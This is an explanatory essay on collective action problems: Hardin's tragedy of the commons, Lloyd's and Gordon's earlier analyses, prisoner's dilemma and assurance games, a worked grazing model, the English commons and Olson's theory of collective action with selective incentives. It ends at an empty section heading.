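# The tragedy of the commons, collective action failure and the case for self-governance

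## Shared resources, public goods and free riding

A collective action problem arises when members of a group, each acting in their own interest, produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. In overfishing, for example, every crew on a fishing ground would do better over the years if all the crews caught less, yet each has a reason to keep catching as much as it can.

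Two well-known arguments hold that groups in this position will generally fail. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that herders with a pasture open to all will graze it to ruin. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that, except in small groups, rational and self-interested people will not act for a shared interest unless they are compelled or given a special incentive. Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, accepted the logic of both arguments but thought they applied less widely. She argued in *Reflections on the Commons* (1990) that people's ability to escape such a trap varies from case to case and depends in large part on whether they can change the rules under which they act.

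### Four kinds of goods

Economists classify goods by whether a provider can keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use does not diminish it |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to exclude users** | Private good: food | Club good: a theatre performance |
| **Hard to exclude users** | Common-pool resource: a fish stock | Public good: national defence |

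A common-pool resource is a resource that is hard to keep people from using, and what one user takes leaves less for the rest. A public good is also hard to keep people from using, but one person's use does not diminish it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Sally's enjoyment of national defence takes nothing away from Bob's, and she could not exclude him from it. A theatre, by contrast, can exclude people without tickets, though one more spectator takes nothing away from the others until the seats run out.

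Paul Samuelson distinguished private from public goods in 1954, James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. The Ostroms also treated excludability and rivalry as matters of degree. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) discusses how the difficulty of excluding people depends on the available technology and institutions as well as on the good itself. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of rangeland, where keeping out other people's animals was very expensive before barbed wire was invented and much more practical afterwards.

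A single place can supply several kinds of good. A forest provides timber, which nobody else can use once a logger takes it, and flood control, which one village can enjoy without reducing the next village's protection. A fish is part of a common-pool resource until a crew catches it, when it becomes a private good. This contributes to overfishing, because the crew keeps the full market price of the fish while all crews share the loss to the stock. People can also overuse a common-pool resource by putting too much into it, as when they release waste into a river or the atmosphere.

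### The resource and the rules that govern it

Who may use a resource and how much they may use are questions about property, and the same fishery could fall under any of four arrangements. Under open access, anyone may use the resource and no rules limit use. Under common property, a defined group holds the resource, can exclude outsiders and can set rules for its members. Under private property, an individual or firm has the right to exclude others. Under state property, a government has that right and regulates use.

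Writers on the commons long confused open access with common property. The economists Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop objected in 1975 that "common property is not everyone's property", a line quoted in Dietz and colleagues' history of the confusion. Hardin's pasture is open to all, so it is a case of open access. Usage still varies. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* reserves "common-pool resource" for cases in which a community can keep outsiders out. This makes exclusion part of the term's definition, whereas Ostrom treats it as a rule that people may or may not have made.

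In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues agree with Hardin that valuable common-pool resources degrade under open access. They reject the further claim that users cannot themselves replace open access with group or individual property, because users have done so throughout history. Legal ownership does not always prevent open access, either. In the 1960s and 1970s, many governments took over forests, pastures and inshore fisheries, but many of them lacked the staff to monitor these resources. The takeovers also stripped local restrictions of their legal standing. As Dietz and colleagues recount, the result was often open access to resources that the state legally owned.

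### External costs and free riding

The usual explanation of why open access does damage begins with external cost, a cost of someone's action that falls on other people. The person acting has no private reason to take it into account.

Suppose ten crews share a bay, and one considers fishing an extra day. It would land fish worth 100 and spend 60 on fuel and wages, for a gain of 40. But the extra fishing thins the stock, and each of the other nine crews loses 10 from its catch. The external cost is therefore 90, and the ten crews together are 50 worse off. The first crew still gains 40, so it goes out. If all ten crews reason the same way, each gains 40 from its own extra day, loses 90 to the other nine crews' extra days, and ends up 50 worse off.

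H. Scott Gordon and Milner Schaefer reached the same result in the 1950s by modelling fisheries with more biological detail. In their model, fishing effort under open access settles above the level that would give the largest sustainable catch. It is even further above the level that would give the largest profit, because each fisher considers only the cost of their own effort and ignores the costs it adds for others.

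Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without bearing a share of its cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* summarizes the reasoning behind it. If others produce the good, I will have it without contributing, and if they don't, my contribution alone won't produce it, so either way I do better to keep my money. This reasoning holds only if my benefit depends mainly on what others give, my contribution costs me more than it brings back to me, and my choice has little effect on theirs. A listener to public radio is in roughly this position. When enough people think this way, the good may never be produced, and there is then a free rider problem even though nobody is riding free.

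Ostrom and colleagues point out that users of a common-pool resource can free ride in two ways, by taking too much and by leaving the upkeep to others. A farmer might, for example, draw water from an irrigation canal but stay at home on the day the neighbours clear the silt. Somebody has to spend time negotiating rules against free riding and watching for breaches, but the rules protect everyone, including those who did none of this work. The rules are therefore also a public good, and people have a reason to free ride on making them. Any account of how communities govern themselves has to explain how they overcome this further obstacle, which less careful accounts leave out.

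### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of the problem called the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried the game on two colleagues in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that made it famous. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge.

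Staying silent is cooperation here, and confessing is defection. Two fishing crews might cooperate by keeping to a modest catch and defect by exceeding it. The table uses the payoffs in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, with crew A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. B has the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect. Each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

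Joint defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. If both crews defect, each gets 1, and a crew that switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops to 0. The other outcomes are not equilibria because at least one crew can gain by defecting. If both cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5. If only one cooperates, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 1.

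This argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs. Defecting alone must yield the most, followed by joint cooperation, joint defection and cooperating alone. In Ostrom's version with two herders, each gets 10 units of profit if both show restraint and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder gets 11 and the other gets −1. A herder gains only one unit by overgrazing while the other holds back, but when both overgraze, each gets 10 units less than under joint restraint.

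The argument does not require malice or ignorance either. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs. Talking beforehand changes nothing if promises are not binding, because even if B sincerely promises restraint, A still gets 5 by defecting and 3 by holding back. The argument does require that the players meet only once. If they play repeatedly, each can respond to a defection in later rounds, which changes the calculation.

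### The assurance game

Ostrom observes in *Reformulating the Commons* that economists have often modelled the use of a common-pool resource as a prisoner's dilemma, played once or a fixed number of times. But not every free rider problem has that form. A person might prefer to avoid paying for a police force that millions of others support, but gladly join a local patrol where no police exist. Defection is not dominant for that person, because the better choice depends on what others do.

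The assurance game, or stag hunt, isolates this possibility. The fable comes from Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both take part, while either can catch a hare alone. A typical set of payoffs looks like this:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B hunts stag, A gets 4 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so A should hunt stag. If B hunts hare, A gets 0 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so A should hunt hare. There are two Nash equilibria. Both hunters can hunt stag and get 4 each, or both can hunt hare and get 3 each, and both prefer the first. The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in one comparison, because joint cooperation gives each player more than defecting on a partner who cooperates.

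Cooperation is still risky. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt the stag or the hare will expect a payoff of 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so will hunt the hare. With these payoffs, hunting the stag is better only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to join in. When success requires everyone, the risk grows with the size of the group. If ten people must all take part, and each of the other nine independently has a 50% chance of doing so, a person who takes part has a 1 in 512 chance of success.

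David Hume's example of a shared meadow, from 1739–40, can be read as an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on the number of owners. Hume thought two neighbours could agree to drain the meadow because each sees that the whole project collapses if he fails to do his part. Neither can get a drained meadow by shirking, so they are in an assurance game if the drainage is worth the labour. Among a thousand owners, each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the others, which is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

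The economist C. Ford Runge argued in the early 1980s that villagers in poor countries who share a resource are usually nearer to the first case. Their families have lived in the same place for generations and expect to stay, and they depend on land whose yield they cannot predict from year to year. Runge thought it implausible that free riding would be their best choice whatever their neighbours did, and suggested that they would prefer to limit their own use as long as others committed to do the same. As Dietz and colleagues summarise it, the argument is based on the villagers' circumstances, not on measurements of their payoffs. It therefore shows that the prisoner's dilemma should not be the default assumption, but it does not establish how many villages fit the alternative.

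People's motives matter as well as their material circumstances. Ostrom and colleagues distinguish people who never cooperate in such dilemmas from people who will cooperate once they have some assurance that free riders will not exploit them. Two people of the second kind might face the 5, 3, 1, 0 table, with the payoffs in money. If each dislikes cheating a cooperative partner enough to prefer getting 3 by cooperating to getting 5 by cheating, they are playing an assurance game, even though the monetary payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

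### Why the remedy differs

The two games can look identical to an outside observer, because joint defection is an equilibrium of both. A depleted fishery could result from either game, and each would need a different remedy.

In an assurance game, players may fail to cooperate because they lack confidence in each other. Anything that gives them that confidence can be enough, such as a public commitment, a way of seeing what the others are doing, or one respected member who visibly goes first. Once everyone is cooperating, no one has to be punished, because each player wants to cooperate if they expect the others to. Runge saw village institutions as a way for each user to know that the others were keeping to the agreed rules.

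The same measures do not help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a crew that is certain of its rival's restraint can still collect 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. The payoffs have to change. If the crews set up a fine of 3 for any defection, defecting against a cooperator yields 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −2, less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation is then the dominant strategy. With a fine of only 1, defecting against a cooperator would still yield 4 rather than 3, so weak enforcement can fail even when everybody agrees with the rule.

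Confusing an assurance game with a prisoner's dilemma leads to the wrong remedy. Treating an assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma invites an outside authority to impose penalties on people who mainly needed to see what their neighbours were doing, and perhaps to remove the local arrangements that let them see it. The opposite mistake produces pledges that each signatory has a reason to break.

Ostrom objected that the usual policy advice treats the rules of the game as fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prisoners cannot change the terms that the prosecutor sets, but many people who share a resource can talk, draw up rules and pay someone to enforce them. Ostrom thought these models were dangerous when used as metaphors, because analysts then assume that constraints they held fixed for convenience also bind real users. A payoff table cannot show whether a particular group is able to set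 up a fine and enforce it.

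## Hardin's tragedy of the commons

In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) recalled writing his 1968 article as a retiring president's address to a regional division of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Its subject was human population growth, and the famous pasture takes up only a few paragraphs. Most later readers remembered the pasture but not the population argument it was meant to support.

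### The argument of the 1968 article

Hardin opened with the nuclear arms race. J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York had concluded that the great powers were gaining military strength while losing security, and that this dilemma had no technical solution. Hardin defined a technical solution as one that changes only scientific techniques and requires almost no change in people's values or conduct. He argued that population growth has no technical solution either. Better crops can feed more people, but if nothing limits births, the population will grow until food is short again.

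Hardin uses the example of a pasture open to all to explain why nobody holds back. For centuries, war, poaching and disease may keep people and cattle few enough for the land to support. Once life becomes more secure, each herder asks what he would gain by adding an animal. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain Hardin puts at nearly +1. Every herder shares the harm from the overgrazing it causes, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another, and so does everyone else. Hardin concludes that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all".

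Hardin treated pollution as the same problem in reverse. A factory owner pays the full cost of purifying waste but bears only a share of the damage from dumping it. Hardin thought private property could protect a pasture, because an owner can fence it, but nobody can readily fence air or flowing water. Property can even encourage pollution, as when a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream assumes a right to muddy it. Hardin proposed laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to discharge it.

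Hardin's real target was population growth. According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, he learned as a zoology student about Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Hardin compared parents to the herder, because they enjoy their children while the whole population shares the economic cost. *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) recounts that he called the freedom to breed "intolerable" and rejected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights' principle that families should decide their own size.

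Hardin also rejected appeals to conscience. Suppose a campaign persuades conscientious couples to have fewer children, while other couples ignore it. If children tend to take after their parents, through genes or upbringing, each generation will contain a smaller proportion of people who respond to such campaigns. He thought the appeals would also make people more anxious in the meantime.

That argument is about births and does not carry over to herders, who can limit their cattle without having fewer children. Hardin gave a more general one in a later encyclopedia entry for Econlib, an online economics library. A single selfish user gains an advantage over those who hold back, and some of them stop once they see that they are losing out. This version does not depend on heredity, only on people being unwilling to keep showing restraint while others exploit it. Johnson, a philosopher at St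 Lawrence University, argued that a person's duty in a tragedy of the commons is to support a collective agreement, because cutting one's own use without one achieves nothing.

Hardin proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He used "coercion" broadly enough to include taxes and parking meters. In his example, a person might like to rob banks but supports a law that stops everyone from doing so, because he does not want others to rob them. Hardin required the agreement of only a majority of the people affected, so a minority could be coerced without having agreed.

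This left two alternatives to an open pasture. The state can regulate how much people use, or it can divide the resource into private property. Frischmann and colleagues point out that both depend on government, but that officials make the daily decisions under regulation while owners make them under private property. Hardin admitted that private property combined with inheritance is unjust, but he preferred injustice to total ruin.

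### Lloyd, Gordon and the older argument

The basic idea was very old by 1968. Banner (2018), in *The Banality of the Commons*, traces it to Aristotle, who observed that people take the least care of what they hold in common. Hardin took the pasture example from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford professor of political economy who lectured on population in 1832 and published the lectures the next year.

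Lloyd wanted to fill a gap in Malthus's theory. Malthus had thought that sexual passion would keep most people from limiting their families. Lloyd argued that even people who could master their passions would have little reason to limit their families. He began with two people who work together and split the proceeds. If one works harder, half of the extra product goes to the other, and if one works less, the other bears half of the loss. With more partners, each has even less incentive to work hard.

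Lloyd then asked, in a passage reprinted in the magazine The Land, why cattle on a common were so "puny and stunted". When a farmer adds cattle to his own fully stocked field, they eat grass that his other cattle would have eaten, so he gains nothing. On a common, the added cattle mostly eat grass that other people's animals would have eaten. Lloyd thought a prudent owner would stop adding cattle at a "point of saturation" on either kind of pasture, though that point differed between the two. In his account, herds therefore stop growing eventually, whereas Hardin's herders add animals "without limit".

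H. Scott Gordon's fishery model grew out of a survey of the industry on Prince Edward Island that he carried out for a Canadian government board in 1951. He found that in some fisheries, especially lobster, the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially while landings had not risen for years. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, explained such waste in terms of rent, the surplus that a resource yields above the cost of working it. A sole owner of a fishery would stop adding boats when one more would cost more than it added to the value of the total catch. Under open access, boats keep arriving as long as the average boat covers its costs, and by the time they stop, the rent is gone. Gordon thought this was why fishermen were not wealthy even though the sea was so rich.

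Hardin did not cite Gordon, and he may not have needed to, since practical people had reached the same conclusion without theory. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, quotes two American fisheries biologists who wrote in 1919 that salmon canners in Alaska would "thankfully accept and place in cans" any fish a competitor spared for spawning.

### A model of grazing

A small model makes the argument exact. Suppose *n* herders share a pasture, and each chooses a herd size once, without knowing the others' choices. If the herds total *G* animals, each animal is worth 100 − *G*, because crowding leaves less grass for each one. An animal costs 10 to keep, so its owner gains 90 − *G* from it.

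Consider a herder with *g* animals, and let *H* be the number that everyone else grazes, so that *G* = *g* + *H*. This herder's gain is

*g* × (90 − *H* − *g*).

Adding an animal brings in 90 − *H* − *g*, but it also lowers the value of each of the herder's own *g* animals by 1. The gain is largest where these two effects balance:

90 − *H* − *g* = *g*.

The left side is 90 − *G*, which is the same for everyone, so all the herds must be the same size and *G* = *ng*. Substituting this gives 90 − *ng* = *g*, and therefore

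*g* = 90/(*n* + 1) and *G* = 90*n*/(*n* + 1).

The total gain is *G* × (90 − *G*).

| Herders | Animals per herder | Total herd | Gain per herder | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 81 | 729 |
| Very many | Close to 0 | Close to 90 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

Suppose eight of nine herders graze 9 animals each. The ninth gains 80 from a herd of 8, 81 from a herd of 9 and 80 from a herd of 10. When all nine graze 9 animals, no herder can gain by changing the size of their own herd, although together they are giving up 64% of what the pasture could yield.

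If the nine herders start with five animals each, which gives the best total of 45, a 46th animal brings its owner 44 after costs and takes 1 from the value of each of the other 45. The owner bears only 5 of that loss of 45, which is Hardin's fraction, and comes out 39 ahead, while the nine herders together are 1 worse off. Each further animal does more damage to the group than the one before it, but until the total reaches 81, a herder with fewer than nine animals still gains by adding one.

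The model also illustrates Hardin's idea of a problem without a technical solution. Suppose better grass raises the value of an animal from 100 − *G* to 190 − *G*. A sole owner would now graze 90 animals and gain 8,100. A very large number of herders would together graze close to 180 and again gain almost nothing.

The ruin in this model is economic, however. The herders lose their surplus, but the grass does not die, because the model covers a single season and leaves out how fast the pasture recovers. Hardin predicted physical exhaustion, which requires a further assumption about regrowth. Karpoff makes a related distinction between Hardin, who worried about exhausting the resource, and economists such as Gordon, who worried about losing its value. That loss can occur even if the resource survives.

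### The assumption that does the work

Hardin's story assumes that anyone may bring cattle, the herders do not talk to each other, no rules limit grazing, nobody responds to what others did in earlier seasons, and all the herders are alike. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

Treating the herders as identical mostly keeps the algebra simple. If some have lower costs than others, they can keep part of the surplus even under free entry, so the loss is smaller than the full value of the resource. Overuse begins with the second herder, but free entry determines how severe the loss is. Two herders who can keep everyone else out lose 225 of a possible 2,025, or about 11%, while free entry by identical herders eventually eliminates the whole gain.

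As in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, talk alone does not help. Nine herders could agree to graze five animals each, which would give each of them 225 instead of 81. But if eight keep the agreement, the ninth does best by grazing 25 animals, which would give him 625. If the herders could remember past seasons, the others could enforce the agreement, for example by enlarging their own herds the next season until the offender cut back.

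The overgrazing results mostly from the absence of enforceable rules. If the nine herders remain as selfish and as similar as before but must pay a fee of 40 for each animal, each grazes five, and the total herd falls from 81 to 45. The herders pay 1,800 in fees and keep 225 among themselves, so the total gain, including the fees, returns to 2,025.

Private property gives the same result. If the herders divide the pasture into nine equal plots and fence them, each owner bears all the crowding on their own plot and again chooses five animals. The result is also the same if the herders themselves set and police a quota of five animals each. The algebra leaves out the cost of inspectors, fences and meetings, so it can't be used to rank the three arrangements or to justify Hardin's choice of only two.

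Any such rule must also cover newcomers. When 45 animals are grazing, each earns 45 more than it costs, which would attract outsiders until the surplus was gone. Karpoff similarly argues that Hardin was wrong to blame free choice in a finite world, and that the real cause is the lack of exclusive rights. The model supports this, because a sole owner with the same freedom and the same size of pasture as the nine herders stops at 45 animals. Karpoff favours private rights and market trading, but the model does not show that these are preferable, because a group can also exclude outsiders and limit its members.

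### The English commons

The historical commons of England usually had such rules. In *No Tragedy on the Commons*, the political scientist Susan Buck Cox (Buck, 1985) showed that only people who had inherited or received a right to graze on a medieval common could use it, and that rules limited their use as well. The economist John Quiggin (2004) writes in *Fallacy of the Commons* that the owners responded to grazing pressure by "stinting" the land, which means capping the number of cattle, and that the practice was almost universal by the late Middle Ages. He also thinks Lloyd could write as he did in 1833 only because enclosure, the conversion of common land into private holdings, had by then destroyed nearly all the commons.

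Hardin explained the long survival of shared pastures by saying that war, poaching and disease had kept herds small. The history of the English commons counts against this explanation, because commoners there had rules that limited their herds. It does not refute the logic of his thought experiment, which concerned a pasture open to all.

Some commons had no rules, and where rules existed, people sometimes broke them. Banner quotes Walter Blith, who complained in 1652 that people overstocked "Unlimited Commons", and Joseph Townsend, who wrote in 1786 that commons "without stint" starved the cattle. Both complaints are about commons that lacked limits. Blith valued a pasture at £300 in common and nearly £1,000 if enclosed, but he was arguing for agricultural improvement, so his figures are not neutral evidence. Defenders of the common fields replied that established norms governed the fields'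 use and that the poor depended on them. Historians still disagree about how well the system worked. Buck herself attributes its decline partly to widespread abuse of the rules, along with land reform and the industrial revolution. Her evidence therefore supports the view that commoners could govern a pasture for a long time, but not that they would follow the rules without enforcement.

Hardin eventually narrowed his claim. The World Socialist Movement's *Uncommon Tragedy* dates the change to a reply in *New Scientist* in October 1988, in which he said the title of his article should have referred to the "unmanaged commons". A decade later he said that, judging from his critics, omitting "unmanaged" was the article's most serious mistake. He accepted that he and Lloyd had analysed only commons where people feel free to help themselves.

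This was a substantial concession, because readers had applied the original claim much more widely. Feeny (1990) reported that some people treated it as a scientific law and that it had influenced natural resource policy. But the revision could have gone further. Hardin now wrote that a managed commons was either socialism or private enterprise, and that either could succeed or fail. A village that limits grazing on its own pasture fits neither category, because the commoners hold the land together, without a state agency to run it or a single owner to profit from it.

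### Hardin's politics and the model

Critics have also attacked Hardin's views on population and immigration, and some call him a eugenicist and an ethno-nationalist. In the 1968 article, Hardin wrote that those "biologically more fit" to hold property and power should legally inherit more. In a 1974 essay, *Living in a Lifeboat*, he compared rich countries to lifeboats with little room to spare, and he opposed aid to poor countries and immigration from them. Frischmann and colleagues note that he later signed a newspaper statement that discussed average differences in IQ between racial and ethnic groups.

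The grazing model does not depend on any of these views. Gordon had already reached its main result from the economics of fishing boats, and the algebra requires no assumptions about immigrants. The criticism is more relevant to how Hardin applied the model.

Hardin's argument for limiting births requires parents to be in nearly the same position as the herder, who bears only a small part of the burden of adding an animal. Parents bear a much larger share because they provide much of a child's food, housing and care themselves. Hardin needed to show that the remaining burden on everyone else was large enough to justify compulsion, which he could not do by analogy with cattle. Banner places the article near the end of a period, from the mid-1940s to the mid-1970s, when many people expected population growth to end in disaster.

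In his lifeboat essay, Hardin claimed that an ethic of sharing leads to a tragedy of the commons, which again treats sharing as open access. Closing a border, like closing a pasture, sets a rule about who may enter. The people kept out usually have no part in making that rule, so it is hard to describe as coercion they have mutually agreed upon.

The model includes only the total gain, so it can't be used to judge whether such a rule is fair. If one of nine herders takes over the pasture and grazes 45 animals, the total is 2,025 whether or not the other eight receive compensation. The English defenders of the commons objected to enclosure on the same grounds, arguing that the poor would lose rights they lived on even if the enclosed land produced more.

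## Olson's logic of collective action

Hardin's herders hurt each other by adding animals to a pasture. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) begins with a similar case, in which firms selling the same product in a competitive industry hurt each other by adding output. All the firms want a high price, but each also wants to sell more as long as the price exceeds the cost of producing another unit. As they all expand, the price falls, and every firm can end up with a smaller profit than before.

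A firm that foresees this still has no reason to cut its output. Suppose 100 equal farms supply a market in which cutting total output by 1% raises the price by 4%, ignoring production costs. If every farm cuts its output by 1%, each earns about 3% more. If only one does, total output falls by 0.01%, the price rises by 0.04%, and that farm loses almost 1% of its revenue. A farm that supplied a quarter of the market would break even if it cut alone, because its 1% cut would raise the price by 1%. A farm with a larger share would gain.

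The farms could instead ask the government for a tariff. But lobbying costs money, and a tariff raises the price for every producer, including those that paid nothing toward the lobbying. Each farm therefore has no more reason to pay for lobbying than to cut its output for the sake of the industry.

### The general claim

Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will not act on a common interest unless their group is quite small or something such as coercion makes them act for the group. He thought this was true even if they all agreed on what they wanted and how to get it. Many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest tend to act on it, much as individuals act on their own interests.

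Olson used the term "collective good" for anything that a group cannot feasibly withhold from some of its members once others have it. The definition does not specify whether one person's use leaves less for the rest, so it covers common-pool resources as well as public goods. Much of the later argument about group size comes from the definition being this broad.

Olson's main illustration was the state. Governments can call on patriotism, a shared culture and everyone's need for law and order, yet no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions. Olson also argued that nobody in a large organisation notices the loss of one person's dues, so a member who stops paying gives nobody else a reason to leave. This was his answer to the objection that a member might expect others to stop paying if he did, causing the organisation to collapse.

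### When one member will pay for everyone

Let *T* be the amount of a collective good, *V* its value to the whole group and *C* its cost. A member who receives a fraction *F* of the group's gain would rather buy the good alone than go without it if

*F* × *V* > *C*.

That member keeps buying until one more unit costs as much as it brings them, which happens when

*F* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*.

The group as a whole would do best to continue until d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*.

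Suppose *T* units of the good are worth 40√*T* to the group and cost 2*T*. Another unit adds 20/√*T* to the group's value and costs 2. These are equal at *T* = 100, where the group gets 400 for a cost of 200. A member who gets a share *F* of the value stops buying when 20*F*/√*T* = 2, which gives *T* = 100*F*².

| Buyer's share, *F* | Amount bought | Value to the group | Value to the buyer | Cost to the buyer | Buyer's net gain |
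|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1/4 | 6.25 | 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If ten members each get a tenth of the benefit, the group buys only 1 unit in total, when 100 would be best. Once one member has bought a unit, the other nine have it too, and no member wants to pay for a second.

In this example somebody always buys a little, because the first small amounts are worth far more than they cost. Olson expected real collective goods to have substantial start-up costs, such as setting up an organisation. If the good also has a fixed cost of 10, a member with a quarter share still gains 2.5 by buying it alone, but a member with a fifth share would lose 2. None of five equal members will therefore start buying alone, even though together they could gain 190 by buying 100 units.

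The same algebra casts doubt on Olson's claim that even an unselfish farmer would not cut output to help other farmers, because nobody would notice the benefit. He compared a farmer who tried to a man holding back a flood with a pail. But a gain too small for any one person to notice can be large when added up over a million people. Someone who valued everyone's gain equally would in effect have an *F* of 1 and would buy all 100 units. Olson's argument therefore holds only if people care mainly about their own share, or if one contribution has no effect on the good.

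### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by how much difference one member makes. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide some of it alone. With the fixed cost of 10, a group of four equal members is privileged, but a group of five is not.

In an intermediate group, no member will provide the good alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether others contribute. Someone who stops contributing increases the burden on the rest, who may then stop as well. Fear of this may keep everyone contributing, or each may hold out for better terms, so Olson thought such a group might or might not get the good. In a latent group, no member's contribution noticeably affects anyone else, so nobody reacts when a member gives nothing. Such a group gets no collective good without coercion or some outside inducement.

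The number of members alone does not determine a group's type. If one of ten members receives half of the benefit, that member will buy 25 units, while ten equal members facing the fixed cost will buy none. Information also matters, because a group can make contributions more noticeable by publicising who has paid. Olson accepted this in a footnote but knew of no group that had done much more than improve information. The concession was significant because members who can see what others do may be able to respond to it.

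Unequal groups get more of the good, but they divide the cost unevenly. Suppose two members receive 60% and 40% of the benefit in the original example, without the fixed cost. Acting alone, the larger would buy 36 units and the smaller 16. Once the larger has bought 36, the smaller has more than it would have paid for and buys nothing. The larger gets benefits worth 144 and pays 72, while the smaller gets benefits worth 96 and pays nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgement by the word. He suggested it could help explain why large countries pay disproportionate shares of the cost of NATO and the United Nations.

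Both members could do better by dividing the cost of each additional unit in the same proportion as its benefit, 60 to 40. Both would then want to continue until they have 100 units. The 64 extra units add 160 in value and cost 128, so the larger member's net gain rises from 72 to 91.2 and the smaller's from 96 to 108.8. If they divided the cost of all 100 units this way, however, the smaller member would gain only 80, less than the 96 it gets by free riding. In an appendix added in 1971, Olson wrote that a trusted leader can sometimes arrange a bargain like the first one and keep part of the gain. Such a bargain is impossible in a latent group, so a leader has to find another way to make people pay.

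### Selective incentives

The other way is a selective incentive, which is a reward only for those who contribute or a penalty only for those who don't. A pay rise won by a union goes to everyone in the workplace, but the union can reserve insurance for its members or persuade the employer to hire only union members (a closed shop). The incentive works only if it is worth more to each person than their share of the cost.

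Some unions used rewards to attract members. Britain's Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in 1851, offered members sickness, unemployment and retirement benefits. American railway unions sold insurance when many insurers would not cover railway workers. Olson thought such benefits could sustain a large union only in exceptional cases, and that most large unions depended on compulsory membership and picket lines. He reported that about 95% of unionised American workers worked under arrangements that made it very hard to avoid joining or paying dues.

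His evidence that compulsion made unions grow is weaker. American union membership rose by 55% in 1937, two years after the Wagner Act permitted the closed shop. But the same law made employers bargain with any union that won a majority vote, and it banned discrimination against union members, so the growth cannot be credited to compulsion alone. Olson admitted that a link between rising membership and strikes over union recognition did not prove which caused the other.

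The American Farm Bureau Federation provides a better test, because its selective incentive weakened while it was becoming more useful to farmers in general. Its county branches gave members first call on county agents, advisers whom the government paid to teach better farming methods. The federation had 466,000 members by 1921. Critics objected to the public subsidy, and an agreement then limited what the agents could do for the bureau. By 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, even though the federation had helped to pass laws that farmers wanted. Membership recovered somewhat once county agents began to administer federal farm payments. Hard times on farms may explain part of the fall, but not why membership recovered when the agents regained their importance.

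Olson concluded that the political power of large lobbies is a by-product of the other services they provide to their members. The American Medical Association helped its members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published journals they needed. In one survey, 89% of Michigan doctors received its main journal. College professors got their journals from separate learned societies, and Olson thought this was probably the main reason their association had much less political power.

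Selective incentives are more available to some groups than to others. In *collective action* (2008), an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, Olson observed that the unemployed cannot make membership of an organisation a condition of employment and have no workplace to picket. Skilled and well-paid people usually organise first. He therefore expected collective action, on the whole, to favour the already well placed.

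Compulsion also cannot explain how an organisation begins, since workers must organise before they can enforce a closed shop. Olson answered that unions started small. The early American ones were independent local bodies in trades such as printing, shoemaking and building, and viable national unions took more than half a century to develop.

Olson called a large group made up of small ones a federal group. In a small branch, people know each other and can use friendship and disapproval as selective incentives. The national body gives the branches a reason to belong by offering them services such as a strike fund or expert staff. Voluntary cooperation among large numbers of people is therefore more feasible than Olson's general claim suggests, provided that most of the pressure to contribute comes from people who know each other.

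### Rivals and partners

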